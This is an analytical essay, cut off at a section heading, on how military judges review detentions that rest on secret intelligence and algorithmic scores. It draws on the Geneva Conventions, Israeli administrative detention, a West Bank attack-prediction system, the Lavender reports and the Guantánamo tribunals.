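# Military judges and algorithmic conclusions whose intelligence basis they cannot see

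## Military detention, secret intelligence and the judge's duty to give reasons

Armed forces hold some people for trial, and they hold captured enemy soldiers until the fighting ends. They hold others without any criminal charge because an officer or official predicts that they would endanger security if released. Lawyers call this administrative detention, or internment where the law of armed conflict (the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war) applies. The prediction often rests on intelligence such as intercepted calls, informants' reports, images and captured records. States keep much of that material secret from the detainee, and sometimes from the judge.

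The problem of judging secret intelligence is older than computers, but software has added to it. Intelligence agencies use programs to sort and summarise what they collect, and the output can become a reason to detain, try or target somebody. Such an algorithmic conclusion may be a flag, score, match, ranking or written summary. A judge who has to approve the result may never see the intelligence basis, meaning the intercepts, reports and records behind it. Or the judge may see all of it but find nobody who can explain how the software reached its conclusion.

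### Who decides

A military judge is an officer or official who decides cases in a military court, a military commission or a detention review. In a criminal trial the job resembles a civilian judge's, but in internment the first check often comes from a review board, whose members may be serving officers and whose lawyer may belong to the same armed forces as the soldiers who captured the detainee.

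*Procedures for internment review under the Fourth Geneva Convention* (Wood, 2024) describes how Britain and New Zealand review internment. Tim Wood, a military lawyer and provost marshal of the New Zealand Defence Force, worked on detainee reviews in Iraq while serving with British forces. Under British doctrine, a Detention Authority takes the initial decision. A separate Detention Review Authority, which has its own legal adviser and members from outside the operational chain of command, then re-examines it. New Zealand's manual likewise bars the capturing commander from influencing the reviewer. Wood thinks that, besides this separation, reviewers need the power to make binding decisions and the courage to use it. Commanders who felt that someone was questioning their judgment gave Wood a "distinctly frosty" reception.

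Civilian judges tend to become involved later, or where conditions are calmer. Inquiries into the Iraq war held that a judicial officer, possibly a civilian, should lead reviews once conditions settle. In some countries a detainee can also petition an ordinary court. Teferra (2016), in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict*, quotes a 2002 ruling by Israel's Supreme Court, a civilian court, that the judge must decide whether, in the judge's own opinion, there is enough material to justify continuing the detention, not whether a reasonable officer could have ordered it. A judge can hardly form that opinion without seeing the material.

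### What the Fourth Geneva Convention requires of a review

Interned civilians get an individual review of whether they are dangerous, but prisoners of war do not, because membership of the enemy's forces is enough to establish that they are. *Internment in Armed Conflict* (2014), an opinion paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, attributes the difference to how little the captor usually knows about a civilian. Armies often detain civilians based on intelligence, and the review is meant to determine whether that intelligence is reliable and whether the person's conduct meets the high legal standard for internment.

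The Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) sets different standards and procedures for internment on a state's own territory and in occupied territory. A state may intern a civilian on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Article 43 entitles the internee to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and the court or board must review the case at least twice a year after that. In occupied territory, the ground for internment is "imperative reasons of security". Article 78 leaves the occupying power to set up a regular procedure with a right of appeal, followed by review "if possible every six months". Teferra reads the six-month interval as an aspiration, so a longer one may be lawful. He also argues that a board standing in for a court must have a court's independence and the power to order release.

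Lawyers agree that the assessment must be individual. According to *GC IV*, an EJIL: Talk! post on the Red Cross's updated commentary, the question is whether this particular civilian poses a threat that warrants internment. On that reading, a score that places a man in a risk group because of whom he phones cannot by itself establish that he is such a threat.

In the official text of the Fourth Geneva Convention published by Switzerland's foreign ministry, neither article 43 nor article 78 requires the captor to tell internees why they are being held. Article 71 does require an occupying power that prosecutes someone to give that person the particulars of the charges promptly, in writing and in a language the person understands. For internees, the equivalent duty comes from article 75 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States and Israel have not ratified. It requires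 the captor to give the reasons promptly but does not specify how much detail they must contain. Hackett and Comninos, two ICRC officials who have written on AI in detention, cite a stricter reading, under which the information must be detailed enough for the detainee to take immediate steps to challenge the internment.

All of this law governs wars between states. Conflicts between a state and an armed group are now more common, and the ICRC acknowledges that the treaties provide neither grounds nor procedure for internment in them.

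### From an intercepted call to the judge's file

A hypothetical case helps show where the basis of a decision is lost. An army occupying a town records a telephone call. A man laughs as he tells his cousin that the things for the wedding are ready and that someone should send the van on Thursday. Some weeks later, the army interns the owner of the phone.

Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text by picking the most likely words. The transcript leaves out laughter and doesn't show any doubt about a word partly obscured by noise. Anyone with the recording could replay it and correct the transcript, so it hardly matters how the software works. But if the signals unit keeps the recording to itself, the mistakes remain in the transcript. This is source secrecy, which means that the judge or the detainee does not get the intelligence basis, because it is classified or because someone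 left it out of the file.

In the next step, translation, a dialect word that covers anything from chairs to spare parts becomes "equipment", and the ambiguity is lost. A second translator with access to the original would notice this, so source secrecy is again the cause of the problem.

An operator then enters the call in a database, recording the number, date, place, the category "logistics" and a link to another number on a watchlist. The form has no field for context such as a wedding. The operator lists the phone's registered owner as the speaker, although his brother made the call. Ordinary record-keeping has now removed the context and the doubt about the speaker's identity, without anyone intending to hide them. Because the source is secret, the judge receives the entry without the call and cannot recover what was lost.

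A model now combines the entry with several hundred other facts about the man, such as whom he calls and where his phone is at night, and returns a score of 0.87. This creates a different problem, called model opacity. Nobody can readily explain how the software got from its inputs to its output, even with full access to both. An engineer could print out every number inside the model and still be unable to tell whether the wedding call had changed the score a great deal or not at all. Methods exist for estimating this, but they have limits. It may also be unclear whether 0.87 is a probability or only a position in a ranking of everyone in the town.

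The analyst writing the summary has the call and the score, and reports that several sources indicate a "logistics facilitator". But the call was already an input to the score, so the summary counts the call twice. A list of sources and inputs would reveal the overlap. To learn how much the call contributed to the score, a reader would also need a model whose scores can be explained.

The judge receives a paragraph, perhaps with a classified annex, and the detainee receives a sentence about support for a hostile group. He could have answered the allegation by naming the bride and sending for his brother, but nobody has told him about the call he needs to explain.

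Hackett and Comninos write of a "double black-box effect" on the internee, who faces both an opaque system and an authority that withholds information. For the judge it matters which of the two is at work, since they can occur together or apart:

| | Someone can explain the software's output | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge sees the intelligence basis** | The judge can weigh the conclusion much like any expert's report. | The judge can read every intercept and form a view of them, but cannot tell what the score adds. |
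| **The judge does not see it** | This is the old problem of the human-written report with hidden sources. Access to the sources would cure it. | Opening the file would leave the score unexplained, and explaining the model would leave its inputs unchecked. |

A state can later decide to disclose sources it has withheld. If a model is opaque, the state can decline to use it but cannot make it intelligible simply by ordering disclosure.

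Two lesser problems can look to a judge like model opacity. A supplier may refuse to disclose how its product works in order to protect a trade secret, but an explanation then exists and a court with the right powers could demand it. The other problem is a shortage of time or training, which can weaken reviews even when no algorithm is involved. The Iraqi camp where Wood worked held so many detainees that staff spent little time finding out why each person was there, beyond where the soldiers had found them. Later inquiries criticised reviews in Iraq that merely restated the earlier facts and opinions, and Wood calls these little more than a "rubber-stamp". New Zealand's manual calls for reviewers with experience of fact-finding and knowledge of military matters, which is sensible but will not help much with a statistical model.

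### What reasons are for

A judge who gives reasons states why the facts meet the legal test. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gathers the arguments for requiring this. The first is that it affects the decision itself, because people who must write out their grounds take longer, consult more and pay closer attention to the limits of their authority. Judges say "it won't write" when they reach a conclusion and then find they can't justify it on paper.

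Reasons also let the losing party see what they have to answer and whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they give a higher court something to check. They encourage consistency too, because a reason is normally more general than the case at hand and so partly commits the judge who gives it to applying it in later cases. If a judge interns one man because he moved money for an armed group, another man who did the same can expect the same treatment, and a man who did not can argue that his case is different.

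Deeks asks how much of the value of giving reasons remains when the reasons stay secret. She compares secret reasons with no reasons at all, and accepts that public reasons are nearly always better. Secrecy least reduces the discipline that giving reasons imposes on the decision-maker. An official whose memorandum must pass through several layers of an agency, and perhaps other agencies, still has to find grounds that will withstand criticism from people who may know more about the threat than the public does.

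Secret reasons can still push a decision-maker to be consistent if other officials know them. Deeks imagines that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, has complete discretion over the release of wartime detainees and gives secret reasons for releasing one of them. Officials in the Defense, State and Justice Departments and the CIA would know those reasons. They would expect a similar outcome in a similar case, and would balk or demand an explanation if the chairman later took the opposite position. Deeks concedes that these officials are a smaller and more like-minded group than the public.

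Secret reasons are less useful for review by others, because the people who receive them often have no power to reverse the decision. The detainee has almost no chance to answer, since those directly affected by a national security decision almost never learn the secret reasons for it. In internment this is a serious loss even for the army, because the detainee may be the easiest person to ask about the evidence, as the man in the invented case is about what "equipment" meant.

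Deeks also observes that military culture does not expect reasons. A general, for example, need not justify orders to majors. She therefore places most hope in agencies and committees that include civilians. A review board of serving officers seems less promising.

Her argument concerns officials who have reasons and write them down for a restricted audience. An unexplained score is a problem even when access is unrestricted, because an analyst who writes that the model rates a man at 0.87 has reported a fact about the model and given even a fully cleared reader little to dispute. Courts accept laboratory tests whose chemistry no judge understands, and a judge could fairly treat a score the same way if someone has measured how often the model is wrong on people like the one before the court and tells the judge. Even then, the judge has a reason to trust the model in general but still needs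 a reason to intern this person.

Hackett and Comninos mention the argument that AI could be more impartial and consistent than people, but they reply that a model built on biased data will repeat the bias and may increase it. An opaque model may well treat like cases alike, but nobody can tell which similarities its results depend on. Hackett and Comninos conclude that a system unable to give internees meaningful information about the reasons for their detention is unlikely to comply with the law of armed conflict.

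### How far armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI

Little is publicly known about the use of algorithms in detention decisions. In November 2025 Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that there were no publicly confirmed cases of detention decisions driven fully by an algorithm. Her statement does not rule out secret cases, or decisions in which software supplies one of several grounds or first draws attention to a person, as Israel's attack-prediction system in the West Bank does.

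Biometric matching is already routine. Pejic reports that coalition forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million people. They used the databases to screen detainees against watchlists and to help commanders decide whom to hold or release. In Iraq, the American programme enrolled roughly two million people. A biometric match is an algorithmic conclusion, but it is fairly easy to check because an examiner can compare the two prints.

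By 2026, intelligence work included large language models, the text-producing software behind chatbots. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warned that access to commercial models gave the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool. A companion piece published the next day, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, criticised the use of such models in foreign intelligence surveillance. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*, reported that in September the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, said AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks.

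*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, covers more ground with less certainty. It cites a 2024 statement in which the then heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said that their agencies used AI for tasks including summarisation. The group judges that agencies can probably also use it to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and guarded public remarks, which are better evidence that the agencies have these tools than of where the results go. It is only an inference that such results reach detention files, though a natural one because the files draw on intelligence reporting.

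The armed forces have the money to adopt AI. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. In targeting, the debate has already turned to whether human approval means much. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said such approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI.

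## Israel: secret files and the West Bank attack-prediction system

Israel has held Palestinians from the West Bank without charge since it occupied the territory in 1967. Military judges review the detention orders, mostly on evidence that the detainee cannot see. From late 2015, the army and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, used a computer system to flag West Bank residents who might be about to attack Israelis. Some of those people later came before the military courts. This is the closest publicly documented case to a military judge ruling on someone whom an algorithm had flagged. Nobody outside the security services knows how often anyone told the judge about the flag.

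### Review under Military Order 1651

Military Order 1651 is the army's consolidated security code for the West Bank. Its rules on administrative detention carry over those of the earlier Order 1591, which *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (Krebs 2012) sets out. A commander may detain a person for up to six months if there is a reasonable basis to believe that security requires it, and may renew the order any number of times. Within eight days of the arrest or renewal, the detainee must appear before a military judge with at least the rank of major, who may approve, cancel or shorten the order. Both sides can appeal to the Military Court of Appeals, and a detainee who loses there can petition the civilian Supreme Court. The Antiwar.com item *Israel Jails Palestinians Who ‘Fit the Terrorist Profile’* is therefore wrong to describe the detentions as "without recourse to any court".

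The first hearing can take place on time. In the case that led to the Israeli Supreme Court's decision in *Agbar v. IDF Commander in Judaea and Samaria*, the army detained a man on 29 March 2007, alleging that he was active in Hamas, and a military judge approved the six-month detention order on 5 April.

The judge must cancel an order if the commander's reasons were not objectively reasons of security, or if the commander acted in bad faith or on irrelevant considerations. Those grounds mostly concern motive, so an order would probably stand if the commander sincerely relied on a mistaken report or flag. To catch the mistake, the judge has to use the broader power to cancel or shorten the order, which requires assessing the evidence independently.

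The judge may depart from the ordinary rules of evidence and examine material that neither the detainee nor the lawyer sees, so the detainee can do little to help the judge assess it. The judge examines this material in an ex parte hearing, where only one side is heard. At the Supreme Court, Shin Bet staff attend the closed part and the justices can question them. Krebs did not study the military courts' closed sessions, so it is harder to say how often a military judge can question an intelligence officer and how often the judge has only a file. The difference would matter a good deal if part of the file came from software, because a prosecutor who only received that part could not explain what went into it.

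Such testimony rarely becomes public. The Jerusalem Post was able to publish a Shin Bet agent's evidence in an Israeli activist's administrative detention case because a court issued an unusual order allowing it.

### Ten years of Supreme Court decisions

Scholars in several countries had recommended the Supreme Court's review as a model, based largely on a few long rulings. In *Agbar*, for instance, the justices wrote that the court must become a "temporary defense attorney" for the detainee. Krebs, who had earlier advised the court's president on international law, checked this reputation against all 322 administrative detention cases the court decided from 2000 to 2010, including hundreds of short unpublished decisions. She coded each case for fifteen features, such as outcome, length of judgment and use of secret evidence, and then interviewed five retired justices, four state attorneys,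 four defence lawyers, two Shin Bet legal advisers and two former detainees.

| Legal basis of the detention | Cases | Withdrawn before the hearing | Withdrawn after the hearing | Dismissed | Granted, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military order (West Bank) | 282 | 102 | 53 | 125 | 2 |
| Emergency Powers (Detentions) Law (mainly Israelis) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Unlawful Combatants Law (mainly foreigners) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 1 |

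The court did not order a release or openly reject the secret evidence in any of these cases. Krebs left out one ruling from 2000, on Lebanese men whom Israel was holding as bargaining chips, because it was decided on a point of law and not on whether the men were dangerous. Neither of the two successful West Bank petitions freed anyone. The army brought one to reverse a release that the Military Court of Appeals had ordered. In the other, the court struck down general orders that had let the army hold people for 12 or 18 days without bringing them before a judge.

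The justices seldom explained their decisions. Of the 127 West Bank cases that ended in a judgment, 89 had judgments of one to six lines, and only 15 had judgments longer than three pages. In one complete judgment, the justices said only that they had seen the secret evidence, could not reveal it and found no reason to intervene. Two-thirds of the West Bank decisions do not mention how long the person had been in detention. The benefits Deeks hopes secret reasons will bring depend on someone writing the reasons down, and a decision of a few lines gives the next panel and the military judge below little to be consistent with.

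A former Supreme Court clerk, writing for Human Rights Watch (2016), remembered closed hearings of five or ten minutes, after which the judges called the detainee's lawyers back in and recommended that they withdraw the petition. Krebs says the closed part lasts about twenty minutes. The clerk attributed the judges' caution to the binders, which contained senior officials' warnings of the harm that release would cause. A judge who ordered release would have to take responsibility for defying them. By the clerk's count, the court had cancelled one detention order against a Palestinian since 1967. Krebs dates the only recorded case to 1990.

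Petitions may still achieve something despite the absence of releases. More than half of the West Bank petitions never reached a ruling. According to the interviews, this is because filing a petition makes the Shin Bet reassess the case, and lawyers often use the weeks before the hearing to bargain for an end date for the detention. The state's weakest cases may end this way before the justices can rule against it. But the Shin Bet's advisers told Krebs that many of these settlements gave the detainee only what the service had already intended to give. The detainee's lawyer also has to bargain without knowing how strong the file is.

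The justices' own accounts suggest that the record reflects an inability to disagree more than confident approval. "The judges cannot differ with the ISA story," one told Krebs, using another abbreviation for the Shin Bet. The justice could think independently but had no defence lawyer present to say that something never happened. One defence lawyer gave the example of a client who waited two years for the Shin Bet to tell him what he was supposed to have done, which turned out to concern a murder near his house. The client denied involvement. When the lawyer raised this in court, the justices seemed to know nothing about it, and the man was held under two more detention orders before his release. Four of the five retired justices would have welcomed special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded person in the closed hearing.

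Eleven years later a justice did say in public that the secret evidence was weak. *The Secret Keepers* (Krebs, 2023) describes the case of Abed Al Jaber, whom the army had detained since February 2022 on suspicion of handling money for Hamas and holding a senior post in it. By May 2023 he was challenging his fourth consecutive detention order, and the security authorities had told the court that a fifth would follow. Justices Yitzhak Amit and Yael Vilner concluded from the secret material that the authorities' position was well founded. They noted that he still denied the allegations, but apparently did not treat this as a reason for doubt. Justice Ruth Ronen read the same material and doubted that it justified holding him from February 2023 onwards, but she still voted, "not without doubt", to deny the petition.

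Nothing suggests that an algorithm played any part in Al Jaber's detention, but his case is relevant to what disclosure to a judge can achieve. Ronen saw the intelligence behind the detention and was sceptical of it, yet she still deferred to the security authorities. Showing a judge a model's error rate or a list of its inputs would not by itself change that deference.

### How many people Israel holds now

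When Krebs conducted her interviews, Israel had about 200 administrative detainees, and one of the Shin Bet's legal advisers already compared the process to an "assembly line". By May 2023 there were 1,016. HaMoked's *11,040 "Security" Inmates Are Held In Prisons Inside Israel* gives the Israel Prison Service's figure of 3,577 for September 2025, and the Palestinian news agency WAFA reported more than 3,532 at the start of April 2026. Safa's *ورقة تحليلية حول واقع الأسرى في سجون الاحتلال حتى 25 أكتوبر* (2026) cites a Palestinian prisoners' media office's count of about 3,100 in late November 2026.

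Another Palestinian group counted 460 administrative detention orders in November, according to Safa's *مركز فلسطين* (2026). If that figure, which presumably includes renewals, is right, the military judges received about fifteen files a day. State attorneys and Shin Bet advisers told Krebs that scrutiny weakens when cases come in bulk.

Palestinians from Gaza are mostly detained under a different statute, the Unlawful Combatants Law of 2002. It lets the chief of staff, or a general acting for the chief, detain a foreigner who has taken part in hostilities against Israel or belongs to a hostile force. A civilian district court judge then reviews the detention, again with secret evidence. The statute presumes that releasing a member of such a force would harm security, but in 2008 the Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence that the particular detainee poses a threat. Under that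 ruling, software that only identified a man as a member of an organisation would not have been enough to justify detaining him.

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, parliament raised the maximum time before a detainee sees a judge from 14 days to 75, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Israel's Justice System and the Genocidal War on Gaza*. Later amendments reduced it to 40 days for adults and 30 for children. Five Israeli human rights groups had petitioned against the changes in February 2024. In June 2026 the Supreme Court issued an order nisi, which requires the state to justify the delays in a sworn statement but does not strike them down. According to the petitioners' account, PCATI's *Israeli Supreme Court Orders State to Justify Amendments to Law* (2026), 1,358 people were held under the law at the end of April 2026, and by the petitioners' calculation at least 50 of them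 had not yet had any judicial review. More than 6,000 people had come under the wartime rules since December 2023, and Israel released over 40 per cent of them without charge.

That is a high proportion, although a release does not always mean the detention was a mistake. Leaked military intelligence data in +972 Magazine's *Israeli intelligence data* suggests that only about one in four of the detainees from Gaza was a militant. The magazine also treats the release of more than 2,500 supposed unlawful combatants as a sign that the army did not believe they were fighters, though it acknowledges that overcrowded prisons were part of the reason for the releases. None of these figures shows whether software had classified the detainees.

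The Supreme Court continued to uphold individual detentions in the same month as the order nisi. It rejected an appeal by Hussam Abu Safiya, a Gaza hospital director held without indictment since December 2024. JNS's *Israeli Supreme Court rejects challenge to detention of Gaza hospital chief* calls him a Hamas terrorist, while Al-Quds' *Israeli Supreme Court refuses to release Kamal Adwan Hospital director* (2026) calls him a Palestinian doctor. Al-Quds also reports, citing human rights sources, that the court relied on secret material.

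### The prediction system

In September 2015 a wave of stabbings and car-rammings began in Israel and the West Bank. Many of the attackers belonged to no organisation, so there were fewer conspirators to intercept and informants to ask. An Israeli intelligence officer told journalists in July 2016 that if soldiers reached such an attacker's house a week before the attack, "the kid doesn't know that he is a ...". The fullest public account of the army's response is a 2017 investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, which AURDIP, a French association of academics, reposted online as *The Facebook arrests*.

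Dozens of intelligence officers first studied the early attackers and interrogated some of them. From these cases they built three or four general profiles, which combined age and place of residence with an assessment of the person's state of mind, based on social media posts and other intelligence. Most of the people who fitted the profiles were under 25. The officers judged that about 40 per cent had personal troubles and saw martyrdom as an honourable form of suicide. Other inputs were any security record and the involvement of relatives in attacks. Residence mattered a lot because a handful of West Bank villages and East Jerusalem neighbourhoods had produced about half of the attacks. To get more data, the services also made a special effort to hack messaging apps.

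The system then flagged residents who resembled the profiles, and intelligence officers held almost daily "risk management sit downs" to decide what to do about them. Haaretz's defence correspondent reported in April 2017 that, in a little over a year, this method had identified some 2,200 Palestinians at various stages of deciding on or planning an attack. The army and the Shin Bet arrested about 400 and gave the names of about 400 more to the Palestinian Authority, whose security forces arrested them and issued warnings. According to the July 2016 briefing, the services did not use the system to look for Jewish attackers.

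How the software turned the profiles into flags is not public, because the military censor removed passages about it from the article. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a judge would have faced only secret sources or an opaque model as well. If the system was a weighted checklist of age, village, relatives and posts, any of its engineers could have explained a flag in a few minutes, and only the secrecy of the sources would have kept a judge from understanding it. If it was a model that had learned its own weights from thousands of variables, even its engineers might have struggled to explain a flag. The checklist seems likelier for the first version, because there were so few attackers to learn from at the start, but this is a guess.

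Guy Caspi, whose company Fifth Dimension sold predictive software to security agencies, told Haaretz that customers choose their own balance between missing a real threat and wrongly flagging someone (a false positive). In his experience, banks worry much more about false positives than intelligence organisations do. He imagined the agencies saying, "I don't care about 2 or 3 percent of false positives." It is unclear whether Fifth Dimension was involved in the West Bank system. If he meant 2 or 3 percent of everyone screened, that would be far more people than have ever carried out an attack. Somebody also had to set a threshold for the West Bank flags, and a judge would want to know who set it and at what level.

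### Two routes to a military court

A flagged person whom Israel arrested could come before a military judge either through an administrative detention order based on a secret file or on a criminal charge of incitement over Facebook posts. Maurice Hirsch, the army's chief prosecutor in the West Bank until 2016, told Haaretz that the law required prosecutors to try the criminal route first. The Israeli Supreme Court has also held that the state should make every effort to bring a detainee to trial. Hirsch said that dozens of posts that seemed to announce an attack led to administrative detention, and that most of the potential attackers who were charged were charged with incitement. Between October 2015 and the end of 2016, the West Bank's military courts received some 160 to 170 incitement cases involving social media.

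It is uncertain how many of these people the software had picked out. Journalismfund's *How Israel Jails Palestinians Because They Fit the 'Terrorist Profile'*, a summary from the fund that supported the investigation, attributes many and perhaps most of the arrests to the prediction system. Haaretz itself is more careful, saying that the "Facebook prisoners" whom lawyers and former detainees described match the criteria from the officer's briefing. This match is only suggestive, because young people from the Hebron area who posted about martyrs would have attracted attention even without the software.

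Soldiers arrested Su'ad Zariqat, a 29-year-old widow, near Hebron in December 2015, and she was detained on the basis of a secret file. By her account, the interrogator showed her a picture of her husband that she had posted with the words "May God unite us in heaven", and was concerned about a word in the post related to *shahid*, or martyr. Her husband had died in a road accident, and Zariqat told the interrogator that Palestinians also use the word for such deaths. She still received a four-month detention order, and then another. If the post was the main evidence, the case against her depended on a translation, and she never had a chance to answer any other evidence the file may have contained. Her home district and her relationship to a dead man described as a martyr also fit the profile closely, but no public document shows that the system flagged her.

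On this route the judge can, in principle, ask for every intercept and report behind the file. A careful judge could check dates, ask whether two reports come from the same informant and look for signs of actual preparation. But the judge would have to know that software was involved to ask how it worked, and the file need not mention it. An analyst might have opened an inquiry because of a flag, collected some posts and informants' remarks, and submitted only those. The judge would see separate pieces of evidence without learning that the analyst had looked for them because of the man's age and village. If the file did cite the flag, the judge would still need its error rate.

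Incitement prosecutions are far more open, because the judge and the accused can both read the posts, count the likes and argue about the Arabic. The argument about the Arabic can matter because the court works from Hebrew translations. Yonatan Mendel, a scholar of Arabic, told Haaretz that these often lose the political and linguistic context. Palestinians use *shahid* for somebody who dies of a heart attack at a checkpoint, and *intifada* can mean a peaceful demonstration. A judge can also check how many of the posts support violence. The indictment of Hiran Jaradat, whose brother had been killed by Israeli soldiers, listed 33 posts, two of which supported violence.

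Yet a trial for incitement does not test the prediction. Interrogators asked Jaradat whether he wanted to avenge his brother by carrying out an attack, and he said no. The court, however, had to decide whether his posts incited other people, and neither verdict would show whether he was planning an attack. The trial also would not normally reveal why the authorities had read his page rather than someone else's. The prosecutions were uneven. An Israeli research foundation counted 175,000 calls for violence posted online in Hebrew in a year, half of them aimed at Arabs, but police figures show nearly three times as many indictments against Arabs as against Jews. To argue that the selection was discriminatory, a defendant would need to know how it worked. Most of those whom the army indicted also took plea bargains, so judges had few contested cases in which to examine these questions.

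The army placed Sami Janazreh in administrative detention in November 2015 on the basis of a file he could not see. He went on hunger strike to learn the allegations, and after 71 days he heard that he would instead stand trial for incitement. The indictment consisted of screenshots from his own Facebook page. If those posts had been the main concern from the start, the secrecy protected very little; otherwise, the charge did not reveal the real reason for his detention.

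The closest thing to a public explanation of the prediction is an expert report by a Shin Bet official, which prosecutors filed in a case at the Ofer military court in February 2016. The report asserted that 70 per cent of attackers who had social media accounts had made "extreme and irregular" statements on Facebook. Haaretz describes the report as one of the foundations for many later arrests and convictions. The figure measures how many attackers had made such statements. A judge assessing someone who has posted but not attacked needs to know how many people who make such statements go on to attack, which the figure does not show. It would be the same if ten thousand other Palestinians had written the same things and never attacked anyone. Still, the report gave the defence a claim to challenge and an author to cross-examine, neither of which a secret file provides.

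As far as the public record shows, no judge has ruled on how the prediction system worked or how often it was wrong. Most of the known decisions are short, so the lack of a known ruling is weak evidence about what happened in closed hearings. But it leaves later courts and defence lawyers with no precedent to use.

### The officials' case

Israeli officials had reasons to think the system worked. In March 2016 border police stopped a taxi on its way to Tapuah Junction, a frequent site of attacks, and found a knife on a 17-year-old girl. The briefing officer said the system had flagged her because she seemed to have problems with her parents and might be depressed. The officer also insisted that people made the decisions, saying "You still need an analyst" because the army could not arrest every 16-year-old with suicidal tendencies from a village that had produced attackers. Attacks fell from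 a peak of 80 attempts in October 2015 to fewer than 20 a month after April 2016. Yisrael Katz, then intelligence minister, inferred that the right people had been arrested: "Arrests were made, terror attacks went down, that means these are the folks".

The girl's case is the best evidence for the system and the least troubling for a court. The flag sent police to look, and they found a knife. A judge could try her on that evidence without relying on any score. But the case is a single success, chosen by the system's own officials, and it does not show how many other taxis police stopped without finding anything.

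The point about analysts also has some force. Israel arrested fewer than one in five of the people the system identified, so someone was choosing which flags to act on. The arrest rate doesn't show what the analysts knew beyond the flag, or whether they recorded their reasons anywhere a judge could read them.

Katz's inference is much weaker. Waves of violence can subside without any arrests, and this one began to subside from an exceptional peak. The army was also taking other measures, including having posts removed, and the Palestinian Authority was making its own arrests. Many of the 2,200 identifications probably came after attacks had already fallen below 20 a month, because they accumulated over a little more than a year up to April 2017. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for an effect on crime from police prediction programs in Chicago and in Shreveport,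 Louisiana, and did not find one. Those programs and cities were very different from the West Bank case, but the studies at least compared outcomes instead of relying on a falling total.

Even if the arrests caused the fall in attacks, that would not show that the army had arrested the right people. If forty of the 400 would have attacked someone, holding all 400 would stop forty attacks but also imprison 360 people who were no danger. Arresting harmless people might even reduce violence by frightening others. Military Order 1651 and the Fourth Geneva Convention both require a judgment about the individual, which cannot be made from a national total. Katz more or less conceded this, accepting that the arrests might have included "borderline cases", people who had perhaps not decided to attack anybody.

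A detained person cannot clear his name by not attacking anyone, since the detention itself would explain why he did not. Krebs points out that this biases judges, because a mistaken release may end in a visible attack while a mistaken detention never comes to light. The army could have gathered better evidence by counting how many of the flagged people who were left free or later released went on to attack someone. About 1,400 of the 2,200 people the system identified appear in neither group of arrests, and most of those arrested for incitement were released after six to eighteen months. The count would be imperfect evidence, since analysts presumably left the less dangerous people alone, and prison or a warning may have changed some minds. But if hardly any of the 1,400 attacked anyone, a flag on its own would be a poor reason to detain. The officials did not give Haaretz a figure for later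 attacks.

The army replied to the investigation that the journalists had used data from the briefing inaccurately and out of context. Its spokesman did not answer a request to identify the inaccuracies. He said that commanders issue administrative detention orders only on established security information, after careful examination, and that the orders are subject to judicial review. Judges do review the orders, but in the same closed hearings whose limits the retired justices described to Krebs.

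### Language models and Lavender

In March 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was training a large language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about people under surveillance. The journalists could not establish whether it was in use. The army declined to discuss particular tools but said that professional staff are integral to its intelligence work.

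It is unknown whether text from such a model has reached a detention file. If it did, it would be harder to recognise than a flag, because a model's paragraph can look identical to an analyst's. The text could also include fluent claims that appear in no intercept. To catch such a claim, a judge would need the calls and would need to know which ones the summary drew on.

The best-known reports about Israeli military AI concern targeting, where no judge approves the decision beforehand. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample and found about one in ten identifications wrong. They also said they often spent around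 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A program that cross-references sources can also rank people by the result, so this description and the account of Lavender as a rating system may partly concern the same software. A judge who is told only that a name came from a database will probably ask whether the entry is accurate, but would not think to ask about the one-in-ten error without knowing that the program also rated the person.

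## Guantánamo: intelligence reports that do not show their sources

In the Guantánamo cases, American judges had to decide how much weight to give an intelligence conclusion when the reader cannot see its basis, and they disagreed. No algorithm was at issue, since people wrote the intelligence reports and translated and summarised the interviews behind them.

The United States has held men at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, since January 2002. In 2004 the Defense Department set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals, panels of three officers who acted as military judges and decided whether each man was an "enemy combatant". The detainee had no lawyer. He had a "personal representative", an officer who could not be a lawyer or act as his advocate, and who could read the classified evidence but not share it with him. The tribunal had to presume that the government's evidence was genuine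 and accurate unless something rebutted it.

Civilian judges later gained two ways to review detentions. A 2005 statute let the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, review a tribunal's decision. In June 2008, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that detainees could also ask a civilian district court for habeas corpus, an order to free someone whose detention the jailer cannot justify.

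### Four documents about a Uighur group

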